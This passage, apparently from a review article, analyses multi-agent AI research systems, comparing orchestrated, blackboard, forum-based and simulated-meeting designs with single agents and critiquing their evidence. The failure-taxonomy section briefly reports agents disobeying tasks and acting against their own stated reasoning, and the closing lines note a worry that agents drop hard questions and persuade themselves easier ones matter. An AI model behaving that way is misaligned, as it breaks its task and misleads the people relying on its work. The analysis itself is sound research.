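The model assumes that agents can adopt an improvement instantly and without extra work, which the half-hour delay in the packing run contradicts. It also assumes that the verifier reports every step. Park and colleagues use this second assumption to explain the result on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Its official tests run only after the agents have finished, and the checks available during the work may cover only part of the task. Two teammates did better than one agent, which passed 52.5 percent of the tasks, but no better than two independent agents. The gap of 1.7 points amounts to one or two tasks. The comparison also favoured the independent agents, because they passed if either of their two results did, whereas the team had to submit one shared result.

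Scores might also explain why the results differ from those of Shi and colleagues, whose agents copied formulas without knowing how good they were. The two experiments used different models, tasks and protocols, so this remains a hypothesis. Rerunning the ring experiment and showing each agent how well its neighbour's formula fits would test it directly.

### Dividing the task

An orchestrator can also give each agent a different part of the task. Kim and colleagues compared this centralised design with a single agent, independent agents, a decentralised group that debates, and a hybrid. They tested 260 combinations of design, model and task, with the same prompts and tools and a matched limit on total steps. The table shows how much three of the designs raised or lowered the average score relative to a single agent.

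| Task | Single agent's score | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 31.8 | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9 | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because an orchestrator can have one agent study the news, another company filings and a third the effects on the business, then combine their reports. The Minecraft tasks are harder to divide usefully, since a single agent can look up a recipe, put the materials in place and craft the object in three steps. The orchestrator had separate agents look up the recipe and the inventory, and their messages used up steps that the crafting agent needed, although that agent could have looked up both itself.

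Even in financial analysis, most of the gain didn't require communication. Independent agents scored about 55 percent, compared with 63 for the centralised group, which gave them about 70 percent of its improvement over a single agent. They did this even though a program only joined their outputs, without voting or choosing the best. This crude method may also explain why independent agents did so badly on the other tasks. A majority vote or a verifier would have made them a stronger baseline, and might have reduced the lead of the centralised and decentralised groups.

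Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures are estimates from the transcripts of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not ratios of wrong answers. The groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, and error amplification had no detectable effect on performance once the analysis included other measures of coordination.

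In their statistical model, adding agents tends to lower the score once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), takes its title from this finding. The threshold is only a rough guide. Decentralised groups improved the score on office work, where a single agent succeeded 63 percent of the time. On an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, a single agent succeeded on only 34 percent of tasks, yet the centralised design lowered the score by 19 percent. The statistical model explains about 37 percent of the variation in scores across combinations it wasn't fitted to, though it correctly predicts the best design for 87 percent of them.

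### Asking whoever has the data

An orchestrator can assign work well only if it knows what each agent can do. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement for questions whose answers lie somewhere in a large collection of files. They divided the files among helper agents, which studied their share in advance. A main agent posts a request on a blackboard, such as a request for a table with patients' ages. Each helper decides whether it has something relevant and, if so, replies with the file's name, advice on how to load it and a sample of the data. Only the main agent can read the replies, so the helpers can't influence one another.

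In the rival design, the main agent had the same helpers but had to choose one by name and assign it the work. The blackboard raised the average share of correct answers across three sets of questions from 24.0 to 28.5 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 27.6 to 31.4 percent with Claude 4 Opus. It also did better with the two weaker models. The advantage was large on astronomy questions, where the collection held 1,556 files and Gemini's score rose from 8.5 to 18.0 percent. On legal and wildfire questions, however, direct assignment was better at finding the right files.

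Salemi and colleagues attribute the blackboard's better results to the helpers' freedom to volunteer. But one post can bring in several replies, so the main agent may have done better because it heard from more helpers. In one example, three of eight helpers answered, and together they covered every file the question required. The blackboard also cost 1.8 times as much per question. Testing an orchestrator that sends each request to every helper would show whether volunteering matters, and testing direct assignment with 1.8 times the budget would show how much of the improvement came from the extra spending.

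A shared notebook gives agents a common record without requests or assignments. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a test by Ou, Vaduguru and Fried (2025) in which agents made travel plans that had to satisfy many constraints. Agents wrote down what they had learned and read the notebook before proposing anything. The notebook reduced invented details by 18 percent, and an orchestrator that steered the conversation reduced errors by a further 13.5 percent in the areas it targeted. With both, 25 percent of plans met all requirements, compared with 7.5 percent for a single agent. There was no comparison with independent agents on the same budget, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from sharing and how much from additional work.

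The notebook was append-only, so agents could add entries but not change them. Meiklejohn connects this to a theorem about computer networks. If a program only adds information, its parts can reach a consistent result without coordinating, but if it has to withdraw or replace information, they need to coordinate. Likewise, the logs in Park and colleagues' workspace are append-only, but an agent has to take a lock before it replaces the file that the team will submit. In the running example, B could add "one seed only" to the record at any time, but the agents would need a rule for who may change the common training script.

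Agents that share a record don't necessarily write for each other. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) compared a memory store that other agents could read with a private one. In one version of the test, GPT-6 Astra wrote to the store in all 50 simulated worlds in both conditions, and the other models also wrote about equally often in each. This may explain why Park and colleagues' prompt had to spell out what a useful entry contains. Agents can still be influenced by notes that nobody addressed to them, so the paper recommends treating any shared cache or scratch directory as a communication channel and logging who wrote what.

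### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

The largest of these comparisons appears to favour communication by a wide margin. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They had separate virtual machines but the same prompt, coordinated on a shared forum, and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens. Independent agents with the same model, each assigned a section of code, found 21 and used 6.5 million.

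The group used four times as many tokens as the independent agents, so the rates are more informative than the totals. The group found 9.9 flaws per million tokens, still about three times the independent agents' 3.2. But Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core directories of each project, while the group could search wherever flaws were easiest to find, and roughly half of the group's flaws lay outside those directories. The group found about 133 flaws in the core directories, or 4.9 per million tokens, which is about one and a half times the independent agents' rate.

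Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure. The independent agents' rate is imprecise, because they could easily have found 16 or 26 flaws by chance instead of 21, which would be 2.5 or 4.0 per million tokens. But the group's rate of 4.9 includes all the tokens it used outside the core directories, so its true rate inside them was higher. The group may therefore have kept some advantage. Anthropic sorted the flaws by location afterwards and didn't rerun the group with the same restriction, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

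The group found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws, or 57 percent. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If those 21 flaws were a random sample of the flaws this model could find in the core directories, then the 133 flaws the group found there were about 57 percent of the total, which would be about 230. The two methods together found 142. The real total is probably higher, since agents with the same model tend to notice the same obvious flaws, which makes the overlap larger than it would be for two unrelated searches.

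Combining the methods gained little, although Anthropic describes them as largely complementary. The independent agents used 6.5 million tokens and added only nine flaws to the group's 266. The group was still finding flaws at a roughly constant rate when it stopped, so it would have found about 64 more with the same number of tokens. A second, independent search would be more useful once the group began running out of new flaws, or if the second search used a different model.

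These results don't isolate the effect of the forum, because the group also differed from the independent agents in its freedom to choose where to look, its review process and the length of its run. Its agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped, but a lone agent can do both. The experiment lacked a comparison group of 45 agents with the same freedom and number of tokens but no forum. The choice of model clearly mattered too, as a group with the same arrangement running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

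### Building one program together

If one agent misses a flaw, another can still find the next one. But when all agents work on one program, one agent's change can break another's work. Anthropic tested this by having groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents had a forum and a shared code repository, where they submitted each change as a pull request (a proposal to merge it into the main version).

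As groups grew, they merged a smaller share of their pull requests. The decline was steep with the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, their agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to files it had written almost entirely itself. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files.

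Anthropic also varied the instructions. Some groups formed their own teams, others received a list of teams to form, and others had a chief executive agent that assigned the work. These differences had little effect, and all the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that no human could follow. The merge rate therefore measures coordination rather than quality, because agents that never touch the same file can merge everything and still produce parts that don't fit together.

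Anthropic's test didn't include one agent building the game alone, so it doesn't show whether a group did better than one agent would have. Stanford University's AI institute reported in *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) that two coding models working together did worse than one. In Park and colleagues' tasks, by contrast, agents could work on separate copies and run a scorer before changing the shared version. The fantasy game had no score for quality, and with 80 agents changing one repository, a copy that worked in the morning could conflict with dozens of other changes by the afternoon.

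## Prototypes that simulate a research team's meetings

Nobody can score the quality of a research idea until somebody tests it, which can take weeks in a laboratory. Many developers of AI scientists have therefore had their agents discuss untested ideas in meetings, as human research groups do. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) mentions an early case from 2024, when the Stanford pathologist Thomas Montine had six AI "virtual scientists" from different fields discuss treatments for Alzheimer's disease.

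A single model can simulate a whole meeting by writing every part. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. One of its prompts tells the model that it is an expert in a discussion with other experts. In the first turn, the model proposes three hypotheses. In each later turn, it reads the transcript, asks questions, criticises the proposals and ends with a refined version. The discussion usually lasts three to five turns and never more than ten. In other systems, each role has a separate agent with its own instructions and context, and sometimes its own model. A critic can then read a finished proposal without the reasoning that led to it, which may make a missing step easier to notice.

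Developers usually end up giving these meetings an agenda, a speaking order and a written summary. In *MatHarness* (2026), a system for materials research, agents that run on different models meet at a "round table". In the opening round, each agent must give a reasoned verdict on every other agent's proposal, and a chair ends the discussion once they agree or reach a limit. The meetings in *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) have even more rules. Agents submit their first ideas privately, a program merges duplicates, and every later contribution carries a label such as "challenge" or "evidence". Agents must submit any new ideas before a cutoff.

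### The Virtual Lab

James Zou of Stanford University, John Pak of the research institute CZ Biohub San Francisco and their colleagues developed the Virtual Lab, the best-known simulated team. A person gives a problem to an agent that plays the principal investigator (PI), the head of a laboratory. The PI agent decides which specialists the project needs. For a project on COVID-19, it created an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist. Every project also has a critic agent.

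In Zou's slides, *The Virtual Lab of AI Scientists*, a team meeting opens with an agenda. The specialists respond in turn, the critic comments, and the PI agent combines the responses and asks further questions. After several such rounds, the PI agent writes a summary that answers the agenda. In individual meetings, one specialist works through a narrower task with the PI agent. The program can also run the same meeting several times in parallel and merge the answers in a further meeting. This resembles voting over independent samples, except that a language model combines the answers.

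The team had to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, that would bind to recent variants of the virus. Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) explains that the agents chose nanobodies over full antibodies because smaller molecules are easier to model reliably. They also decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of starting from scratch. They designed a series of checks using existing software. One program rated how plausible each mutation was, a second predicted how the mutant would fit the virus's spike protein, and a third estimated how strongly it would bind. A weighted score combined the results, and the agents delivered 92 designs.

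People chose the question, wrote the first prompt, told the agents to avoid ideas that were impractical to test, and built tools the agents requested. People wrote only about 1 percent of the words in the meetings, but this figure understates their influence, since a short prompt can set the topic of a long discussion. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* that the quality of the output depends heavily on how people word the agendas.

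In the laboratory, bacteria produced more than 90 percent of the designs as soluble proteins, so most of the mutations had not made the nanobodies unstable. Two of the 92 gained new binding, one to the variants JN.1 and KP.3 and the other to JN.1, and both still bound to the original strain. Binding doesn't show that a nanobody stops infection, and Kim, Kwon and colleagues note that the designs still needed to be tested for this and for safety.

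These results give little evidence about whether the meetings helped. CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* reports Pak and Zou's view that agents with different roles did better than one agent working alone, but gives no figures. According to Kim, Kwon and colleagues, teams of generic agents repeated themselves and often failed to settle on a strategy. This supports assigning roles, but it compares teams with each other rather than with a lone agent. The three modelling programs also did much of the selection, and a lone agent could have used them too.

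Even a direct comparison would have been inconclusive with only two successes. If a lone agent as good as the team had produced another 92 designs, and two of the 184 designs had gained new binding, both would have been the team's about one time in four by chance.

### Co-Scientist's tournament

Co-Scientist, which *Nature* published in May 2026, doesn't gather its agents in one conversation. A supervisor agent keeps a queue of tasks, and a shared memory holds the hypotheses, reviews and ratings. The main steps are:

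1. A generation agent writes hypotheses after searching the literature or simulating a debate.
2. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis with the help of web searches and checks its assumptions one by one.
3. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner each time. For the top-ranked ones, it simulates a debate first.
4. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the best hypotheses. The new versions enter the tournament alongside the originals, so a bad rewrite can't replace a good idea.
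5. A meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms, and the program adds this summary to the other agents' prompts.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, a method from chess. *EvoScientist* (2026), which has a similar tournament, adopted them because a judge only has to say which of two ideas is better, not score every idea on a consistent scale. In Co-Scientist, each hypothesis starts with 1,200 points. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the standard formula gives A an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). The winner takes points from the loser, and more if the win was unexpected.

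Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1,200 is matched against one rated 1,400. The new hypothesis has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24. If a match can transfer at most 32 points, a common setting in chess, the new hypothesis gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or 24 points, for a win. The ratings become 1,224 and 1,376. If the higher-rated hypothesis wins instead, it gains only 8 points from the new one.

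Points only move from one hypothesis to another, so the average rating stays at 1,200 however good or bad the ideas are, and one hypothesis would rank first even if all of them were false. The judge is a language model that reads arguments, so a well-argued false hypothesis can beat a true one with a weaker case. Higher-rated answers were still right more often on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4 percent of the time. But those questions have known answers that a model can often work out by reasoning, whereas a new hypothesis may depend on an experiment that nobody has done.

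Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's later hypotheses had higher ratings than its earlier ones. Gottweis and colleagues interpret this as a sign that quality improved. But the meta-review agent passes on the criticisms that recur in the tournament's debates, so later hypotheses may suit the judge better without being more likely to be true.

Gottweis and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately, and web search had the clearest effect. On a set of ideas already published by other researchers, the reflection agent gave an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. Criticism from other agents helped less. When one correct and one incorrect idea from this set were compared, the correct one got the higher review score 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Guidance from the meta-review agent raised this to 60 percent. On GPQA, rewriting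 by the evolution agent raised accuracy from 70.9 to 75.4 percent, but the 95 percent interval for the gain runs from −2 to 11 points.

### What the laboratory tests showed

Laboratory tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on the tournament's judge. Gottweis and colleagues report several, mostly on acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer:

| Question | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
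| Existing drugs for leukaemia | 5 drugs, chosen after oncologists reviewed the top 30 proposals | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Drugs with no earlier evidence against leukaemia | 3 drugs that experts chose from the ranking | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Drug combinations for leukaemia | 7 combinations | the drugs reinforced one another in 5 combinations in one cell line and 3 in another |
| New targets for treating liver scarring | drugs against 3 targets | drugs against 2 targets reduced scarring in lab-grown human liver tissue |

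Of the three drugs without earlier evidence, only KIRA6 succeeded. It halved the viability of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for a line of non-leukaemic cells. This result justified testing the drug, but another contradicted an important part of Co-Scientist's argument for it. Co-Scientist had predicted that KIRA6 would work best on leukaemia cells with a mutation called FLT3-ITD. The cell line MOLM-13, which has this mutation, needed 1,750 nanomolar and was the least sensitive of the five lines, including the non-leukaemic one.

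In another case, a team at Imperial College London had discovered, but not published, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to enter new hosts. This is the best evidence for the ranking, because the tournament put a correct and unpublished idea first. But it is only one question, chosen by people who knew it had an interesting answer.

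Experts guided Co-Scientist and chose what to test in all the laboratory work, so the results show what scientists can achieve with the system. To measure the system's contribution, a study would also need the experts to choose from a list written by a single model, without knowing which system wrote each list.

### Robert's Rules and written verdicts

In November 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computer network centre released a new version of SciMatrix, a platform with 25 specialist agents. *25位顶尖“AI科学家”参加，这场研讨会很特别！* (Zhang Shuanghu, 2026) describes a session about hydrogen energy. A chief agent invited specialists in energy, chemistry and engineering, and added specialists in materials and the environment when the discussion reached industrial use. The chief agent then cross-checked their views and wrote a report, all within two or three minutes. Users can choose the participants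 themselves and interrupt a speaker.

The developers borrowed from the Delphi method and from Robert's Rules of Order, a manual for running meetings. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) describes the manual's main rules: a speaker needs the chair's permission to speak, must address the motion under discussion, and may speak only a limited number of times. Such limits could stop one agent from filling every agent's context. SciMatrix's agents quote and challenge one another openly, so their discussions are closer to Robert's Rules than to Delphi, in which participants answer privately.

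SciMatrix's developers trained each specialist agent further in its own field, so the specialists may have more to tell one another than copies of one model would. The developers also say that specialists catch one another's false claims, and a separate checker examines every contribution. Zhang Shuanghu reports good feedback from users but does not report a test comparing the system with a single agent.

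*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in another laboratory that control an experiment on defects in diamond, whose quantum spins respond to microwave pulses. The agents hardly meet; a manager agent relays written documents between the others. At each decision point, the responsible agent must give an explicit verdict with reasons, and a rejection stops or redirects the work.

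To choose a research question, proposer agents submitted ideas without seeing one another's, and the PI agent rejected 75 of them over about 30 hours. The proposers kept returning to the same few ideas, which accounted for 52 of the first 56 new proposals. The manager then added those ideas to a list of exclusions that the proposers could see, though they still couldn't see one another's proposals. The next nine proposals covered seven new directions.

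The PI agent finally accepted a revised version of an idea it had rejected. This may have been easier because its instructions at that stage were to choose and strengthen the best proposal unless none was novel, feasible or impactful. The proposal addressed how many calibration measurements are needed to predict the average response of the spins to any sequence of up to L pulses. It showed that 8L² + 6L + 1 are enough, and the PI agent proved that the exact minimum is L² + 1. For three pulses, this reduced the number from 91 to 10.

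The PI agent then rejected the first experimental design because ordinary interpolation would have predicted the same results as the new theory. A second design produced data that met all ten accuracy criteria, but two control measurements failed. The signal had drifted during the morning and jumped when somebody switched on the lights. The PI agent ruled the run inconclusive, and the agents changed the procedure without relaxing the criteria. In the final run, the measured signal was 40.0 ± 0.4 units. The theory had predicted 39.7 ± 1.3, and interpolation had predicted zero.

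In this laboratory, the protocol affected what the agents concluded. The PI agent had set the criteria before the measurements, including the rule that a failed control makes a run inconclusive. When the attractive result came in, the agent only had to apply that rule. But this is one study, and Mansouri and colleagues don't report whether a single agent with the same written rules would have stopped at the same points.

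### Why simulated teams fail

Successful projects are little evidence of how often such teams fail. Cemri and colleagues studied these failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Experts first read transcripts from 150 tasks in five agent frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Cemri and colleagues later extended the work to seven frameworks and used a language model to label more than 1,600 transcripts. The model's labels matched the experts' with 94 percent accuracy, according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026).

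The failures fall into three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives each category's share of failures, based on an analysis of more than 200 transcripts. Problems with the system's specification, such as agents that disobey the task, made up 42 percent, misalignment between agents 37 percent, and poor verification 21 percent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same taxonomy and breaks the failures down further. The table pairs some of its figures with an interface rule that might help.

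| Failure | Share | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent withholds information | 0.8% | required fields in every report |
| An agent ignores another's input | 1.9% | a compulsory reply to each objection |
| The conversation restarts or loses its history | 5.0% | a record outside the agents' contexts |
| The work stops too early | 6.2% | a checklist that the program enforces |
| Nobody checks the result, or only part of it | 8.2% | no acceptance without a verifier's score |
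| An agent checks the result wrongly | 9.1% | none; this needs a better verifier |
| An agent disobeys the task | 11.8% | none; this needs a better model or clearer instructions |
| An agent's actions contradict its reasoning | 13.2% | a comparison of each stated plan with the action taken |

The first five rows add up to about 22 percent, which is a rough upper limit on what those rules could prevent. The category of misalignment between agents also overstates communication problems, because it includes agents whose actions contradict their own reasoning, a mistake that a lone agent can also make.

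A rule can also guarantee that a message arrives without ensuring that the recipient uses it. In *Ask Your Advisor*, agents working on programming tasks often ignored a stronger model's advice if an outside rule decided when they consulted it. Strict formats can also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025) found that 22 to 57 percent of one system's errors, depending on the test, came from answers in the wrong format. That system used a small model from 2024, and current models probably make this mistake less often.

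The percentages may not apply to research agents either. Some of the frameworks that Cemri and colleagues studied, such as AutoGen and CrewAI, are general-purpose, and *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the agents shared a workspace and an orchestrator. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub, and 63 percent of those failures had no counterpart in the taxonomy. Cemri and colleagues also tried to prevent failures with clearer roles and better orchestration, but found that these changes weren't enough.

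### Comparing a meeting with a single agent

Among these prototypes, only Co-Scientist has a detailed comparison against single models. Experts ranked its answers to 11 research questions alongside those of three single models. Its average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and random ordering would give 2.5. This was the best of the four, but its advantage by this measure was small. Two other single models were competitive with it in Co-Scientist's own tournament while using much less computation.

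Some scientists have already stopped using meetings between agents. *QuantumMatterExplorer* (2026) cites research in which the advantages of agent teams largely vanished once single agents had the same number of tokens. It uses one main agent that keeps the full context and gives narrow tasks to helpers with separate contexts. For *Dynamical quantum simulations as laboratories for quantum information* (2026), physicists had agents for literature, theory and calculation report to a manager instead of to one another. A separate referee agent then challenged the combined account, and the physicists reviewed every result before including it. Both designs keep one benefit of a team because an agent can still examine a problem without having read all the earlier reasoning.

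An experiment could test that benefit without a second laboratory. The experimenter would insert known flaws into research plans, such as a design that can't distinguish two theories, and count how many each of three reviewers finds. The reviewers would be the agent that wrote the plan, a fresh copy of the same model, and a meeting of several agents, with the same token budget for each reviewer. If the fresh copy found as many flaws as the meeting, the benefit would come from separate contexts rather than from discussion.

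## Prototypes that coordinate through forums and shared records

Agents in a simulated meeting mostly discuss untested ideas. When an experiment is a program that finishes within minutes, agents can test ideas as they go, and they most need to learn from one another what has already been tried. Several developers have therefore built AI scientists whose agents coordinate mainly by reading and writing shared records, as in Park and colleagues' workspace.

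*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a Harvard system of the same name whose agents improve machine-learning programs. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) studies Station, where agents investigate questions that have no score. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes simulated laboratories connected through a server for finished papers. In two further studies, copies of Claude looked for better ways to train other models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports the April study, and *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reports the August one.

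| System | What agents post | What the system keeps | Who reviews it | How agents get work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoScientists | proposals, comments, results | the best program, a log of all experiments, lists of dead ends | other agents comment; a test for noise decides what replaces the best program | they claim experiments from a team queue |
| Station | papers, forum threads, private mail, chat | accepted papers, threads, experiment reports, private notes | a reviewer agent accepts or rejects papers | they choose a direction and commit to it |
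| AgentRxiv | finished papers | all papers | a language model scores drafts; people checked the reported accuracies | each laboratory chooses its own experiments |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | findings and code | forum posts and code | a server scores each method | each agent starts from a different suggestion |
| Chen and colleagues, August 2026 | a short paper on each method, results, code | a literature survey, the forum, a leaderboard | monitors check the code; a separate program scores the model | each agent chooses its next method |

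### From a proposal to the list of dead ends

AutoScientists normally has nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three analysts propose experiments and six experimenters run them. A simple program wakes the agents in rotation, and there is no orchestrator. Each agent reads the shared records, does one job, writes down the outcome and stops.

A run opens with a forum discussion in which agents suggest research directions, criticise one another's suggestions and vote on whether to continue talking. Once a majority has voted to stop, the participating analyst whose name comes last in the alphabet writes a list of teams and their directions. This rule means the agents don't have to negotiate over who writes it. If a team stops making progress, an analyst can reopen the discussion, and the agents can form new teams.

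In the most detailed test, the agents had to improve a script that trains a small language model for five minutes on one processor. The loss is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The original script has a loss of 0.998. In one run, the agents' first success was to halve the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between updates. The model then made about twice as many updates in five minutes, and the loss fell to 0.9857. Halving the batch again was an obvious next idea. Under the system's rules, such a proposal takes the following route:

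1. An analyst posts the proposal on the forum, where any agent can comment. Each analyst writes two proposals per turn. At least one should be bold, and neither may repeat a listed dead end unless the analyst explains what is different this time.
2. The analyst adds the proposal to the team's queue with a priority, a description of the change and a link to the forum post.
3. An experimenter claims it. The queue has a version number, and the program refuses any edit based on an old version, so two agents can't claim the same experiment.
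4. The experimenter applies the change to the best script so far, trains the model and compares the losses. The second halving gave 0.9913, which was worse by 0.0056, so the old script stayed.
5. The experimenter enters the outcome in a log that all teams can read and posts it on the forum.
6. The team adds the change to its list of dead ends with the value tested, the loss and a reason. In this case, the analyst wrote that smaller batches made the updates too noisy for their greater number to compensate.

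The published procedure has no step in which an experimenter waits for comments or answers them. An objection can therefore save an experiment only if it arrives before somebody claims the proposal.

When a change seems to help, AutoScientists applies the kind of check that agent A's single-seed result needed. The agents estimate σ, the typical variation in loss between seeds, from pairs of runs of the same script. If a change improves the loss by more than 2σ, the changed script immediately becomes the new best. If the improvement is smaller, the experimenter repeats the run with a new seed, and the change is accepted only if both runs beat the best script. In the same run, the agents had twice lowered the loss by reducing how far back in the text some of the model's layers look. When they reduced it a third time, the two seeds gave conflicting results, so they rejected the change.

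This check is less strict than it sounds. Suppose a change has no effect and the recorded loss of the best script equals that script's average. The new run beats the record by more than 2σ about 2 percent of the time and by a smaller amount about 48 percent of the time. In the latter case, the second run also beats the record half the time. The useless change therefore passes about 26 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the agents accepted any improvement. The check is much stricter if the recorded loss was lucky, as records often are. If it was one σ below the script's average, only about 3 percent of useless changes pass.

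### What discussion added to the records

Gao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and compared the results with Autoresearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy in which a single agent repeatedly edits the script.

| Arrangement | Experiments | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71 | 0.9777 |
| No discussion between agents | 50 | 0.9814 |
| No analysts | 50 | 0.9817 |
| No self-organised teams | 71 | 0.9833 |
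| Six independent agents | 50 in total | 0.9833 |
| Single agent | 83 | 0.9773 |

The single agent finished with the lowest loss, but it ran more experiments than the full system, and its lead of 0.0004 is smaller than the variation between seeds (about 0.0007). After 50 experiments each, the full system had the lower loss (0.9777 against 0.9790). It reached a loss of about 0.978 after 34 experiments, while the single agent took 65.

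Repeated runs make this advantage less certain. Three runs of the full system ended at 0.9777, 0.9780 and 0.9795 after 62 to 75 experiments, so the single agent's 0.9790 after 50 falls within the range of these runs. One of the three hadn't reached 0.978 after 64 experiments.

The full system did much better than the single agent when both started from an already good script. Gao and colleagues gave each a script with a loss of 0.9777 and the same list of dead ends. The full system reached 0.9730 in 93 experiments, while the single agent found no improvement in 100. The single agent mostly adjusted settings that were already close to their best values, and it never proposed the first change that the full system found. Each method had only one run, but the gap is several times the seed noise. The list of dead ends was evidently not enough to keep a single agent productive. The full system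 also used more tokens, because Gao and colleagues matched the methods by number of experiments but not by amount of reasoning.

In the run without discussion, agents could post only proposals and results. They couldn't comment, report near misses or reopen the discussion about teams, so the run tests more than the value of criticism. The agents still had the best script, the log, the queues and the lists of dead ends. With these records alone, they accepted nine changes and kept improving throughout the run. Several teams worked out from the log that the model needed more updates, so the agents halved the batch size. But teams also repeated one another's searches, which comments between teams could have prevented.

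For the independent agents, Gao and colleagues also removed the shared records and the analysts. Five of the six agents separately found the smaller batch size, but they then made different improvements that none of them could combine in one script. Judging by the final losses, the records and analysts together account for about a third of the full system's lead over independent agents (0.0019 out of 0.0056), and discussion and reorganisation account for the rest. This division is rough because each condition had only one run and no run kept the discussion while removing the records.

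Six independent agents also did worse than one agent with the same total of 50 experiments, scoring 0.9833 against 0.9790. In Shi and colleagues' search for formulas, dividing the budget among more independent agents helped. Here, each improvement builds on earlier ones, so an agent with only eight or nine experiments can't make much progress. This fits Park and colleagues' explanation of why sharing helps on tasks that require several improvements in sequence.

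Reorganising the teams during a run may contribute little. Agents that formed their own teams at the start and then had to keep them reached a final loss of 0.9806. Agents given the exact teams and hypotheses from a successful run, also without being able to change teams, reached 0.9794, within the range of the full system's repeated runs. Teams that Gao and colleagues had set in advance did worse, at 0.9833, but a bad division of the work may explain much of that gap.

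A large group wasn't necessary either. One analyst and one experimenter reached 0.9777 in 51 experiments, while a group of 14 did worse, reaching 0.9821 in 50. In a test on predicting how mutations affect a virus protein's binding, the score fell steadily as the group grew, from 0.874 with two agents to 0.506 with 14 (higher is better). Changing the model may have mattered more than any of this. With OpenAI's Codex as the agent, one run of the same system reached 0.9765 after 19 experiments.

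The other ablations used three biomedical prediction tasks. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between rows.

| Task | Full system | No discussion | No self-organised teams | Independent agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a drug blocks a heart channel | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.807 | 0.853 | 0.800 |
| Which signals pass between cells | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.628 | 0.435 | 0.708 |
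| How strongly a drug binds to blood proteins | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.836 |

The full system has the best score in every row, but its heart-channel score is the best of three runs, which averaged 0.853, the same as the independent agents' score. The blood-protein test has only 34 molecules, so chance could account for many of the differences in that row. The gap between the full system and independent agents is widest on the cell-signal task, but discussion accounts for almost none of it, since the system scored 0.908 without discussion.

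Across 24 biomedical tasks, the full system beat an average of 74 percent of the entries on human leaderboards, compared with 66 percent for the single agent. It placed higher than the single agent on seven tasks, lower on three and equal on 14. Nearly all of its average lead came from three drug-discovery tasks, including the heart-channel task, on which its score varied widely between runs.

### Research without a score

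Agents in AutoScientists can check within minutes whether a change lowered the loss. Station's agents have no such measure, because they work on questions like whether a program that plays a puzzle game plans its moves. Du and Chung worried that agents would abandon hard questions for easier ones and then persuade themselves that the easier ones were important.

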